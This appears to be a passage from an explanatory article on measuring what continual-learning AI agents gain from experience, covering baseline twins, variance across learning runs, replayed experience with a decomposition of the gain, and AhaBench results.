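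The measured gain therefore depends heavily on the choice of twin. The full learning agent gained 22.8 points over a twin that forgets everything between tasks, but only 2.2 over a twin that keeps records and has frozen weights. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that a gap between an agent with accumulated state and one without it doesn't identify the cause, since the state can include conversation history, tool state and external memory. A comparison meant to measure what weight updates add should use a twin that keeps its memory.

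The twin also needs as many attempts as the learner, because an agent that learns nothing will also solve some tasks on a second try. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent with frozen weights and an external memory solved 22 of 84 previously unsolved tasks. Some part of any such count can be due to chance.

*Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* (2026) averages five runs of an agent without memory and, to save money, uses the result as the baseline for every learning method. This is reasonable for ranking the methods, but if those five runs happened to score two points too low, every method's gain would appear two points too large.

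Repeated learning runs matter because learning is partly random. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) divides the variance of a learned agent's score into σ², the noise from testing one learned version, and τ², the variation in true quality between versions that the same learning process produces. More testing of one version reduces only σ². That is enough for deciding whether to keep using the current version, but one learning run provides only a single observation of whether the learning process usually helps, even after thousands of test tasks.

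### Replaying one agent's experience to the other

Giving one agent's recorded experience to another changes what the comparison measures, because part of what a learning agent gains is the ability to choose better actions, and the second agent doesn't choose the actions in the recording. The comparison may still seem fairer, since both agents learn from, or respond to, identical material.

Suppose the learner discovers in its first week that a hotel site's price filter is broken, so it starts sorting the list by hand and learns how the site's sorting works. The frozen twin still uses the filter. If the evaluator replays the twin's runs to the learner, the learner keeps seeing the broken filter and never practises sorting. Replaying the learner's runs to the twin instead makes the twin start from pages it would not have reached on its own.

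With S(own) as the learner's test score after its own experience, S(twin) as its score after learning from the twin's recorded runs, and S(0) as the score without learning, the total gain is

S(own) − S(0) = [S(twin) − S(0)] + [S(own) − S(twin)]

The first bracket measures how much the learner can learn from experience another agent collected, and the second measures what it gains by collecting its own. An evaluator who replays the twin's experience measures only the first, and could conclude that two learning methods are equally good when one explores much better.

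Replayed experience is still the right choice for comparing how well methods learn from the same material. *AhaBench* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides a low-cost protocol that gives every method the same recorded experience. Methods that change how the agent acts while it is learning have to go through the full series of tasks instead. The benchmark's main test keeps the later task fixed and varies only what came before it. In one part, an agent must explain a mystery by asking questions, either with no preparation or after six other mysteries whose solutions it can still read. The earlier mysteries raised Qwen 3.6 Plus's score by 12.6 points out of 100, with a 95% interval of 7.4 to 20.0. The intervals for the other four models included zero.
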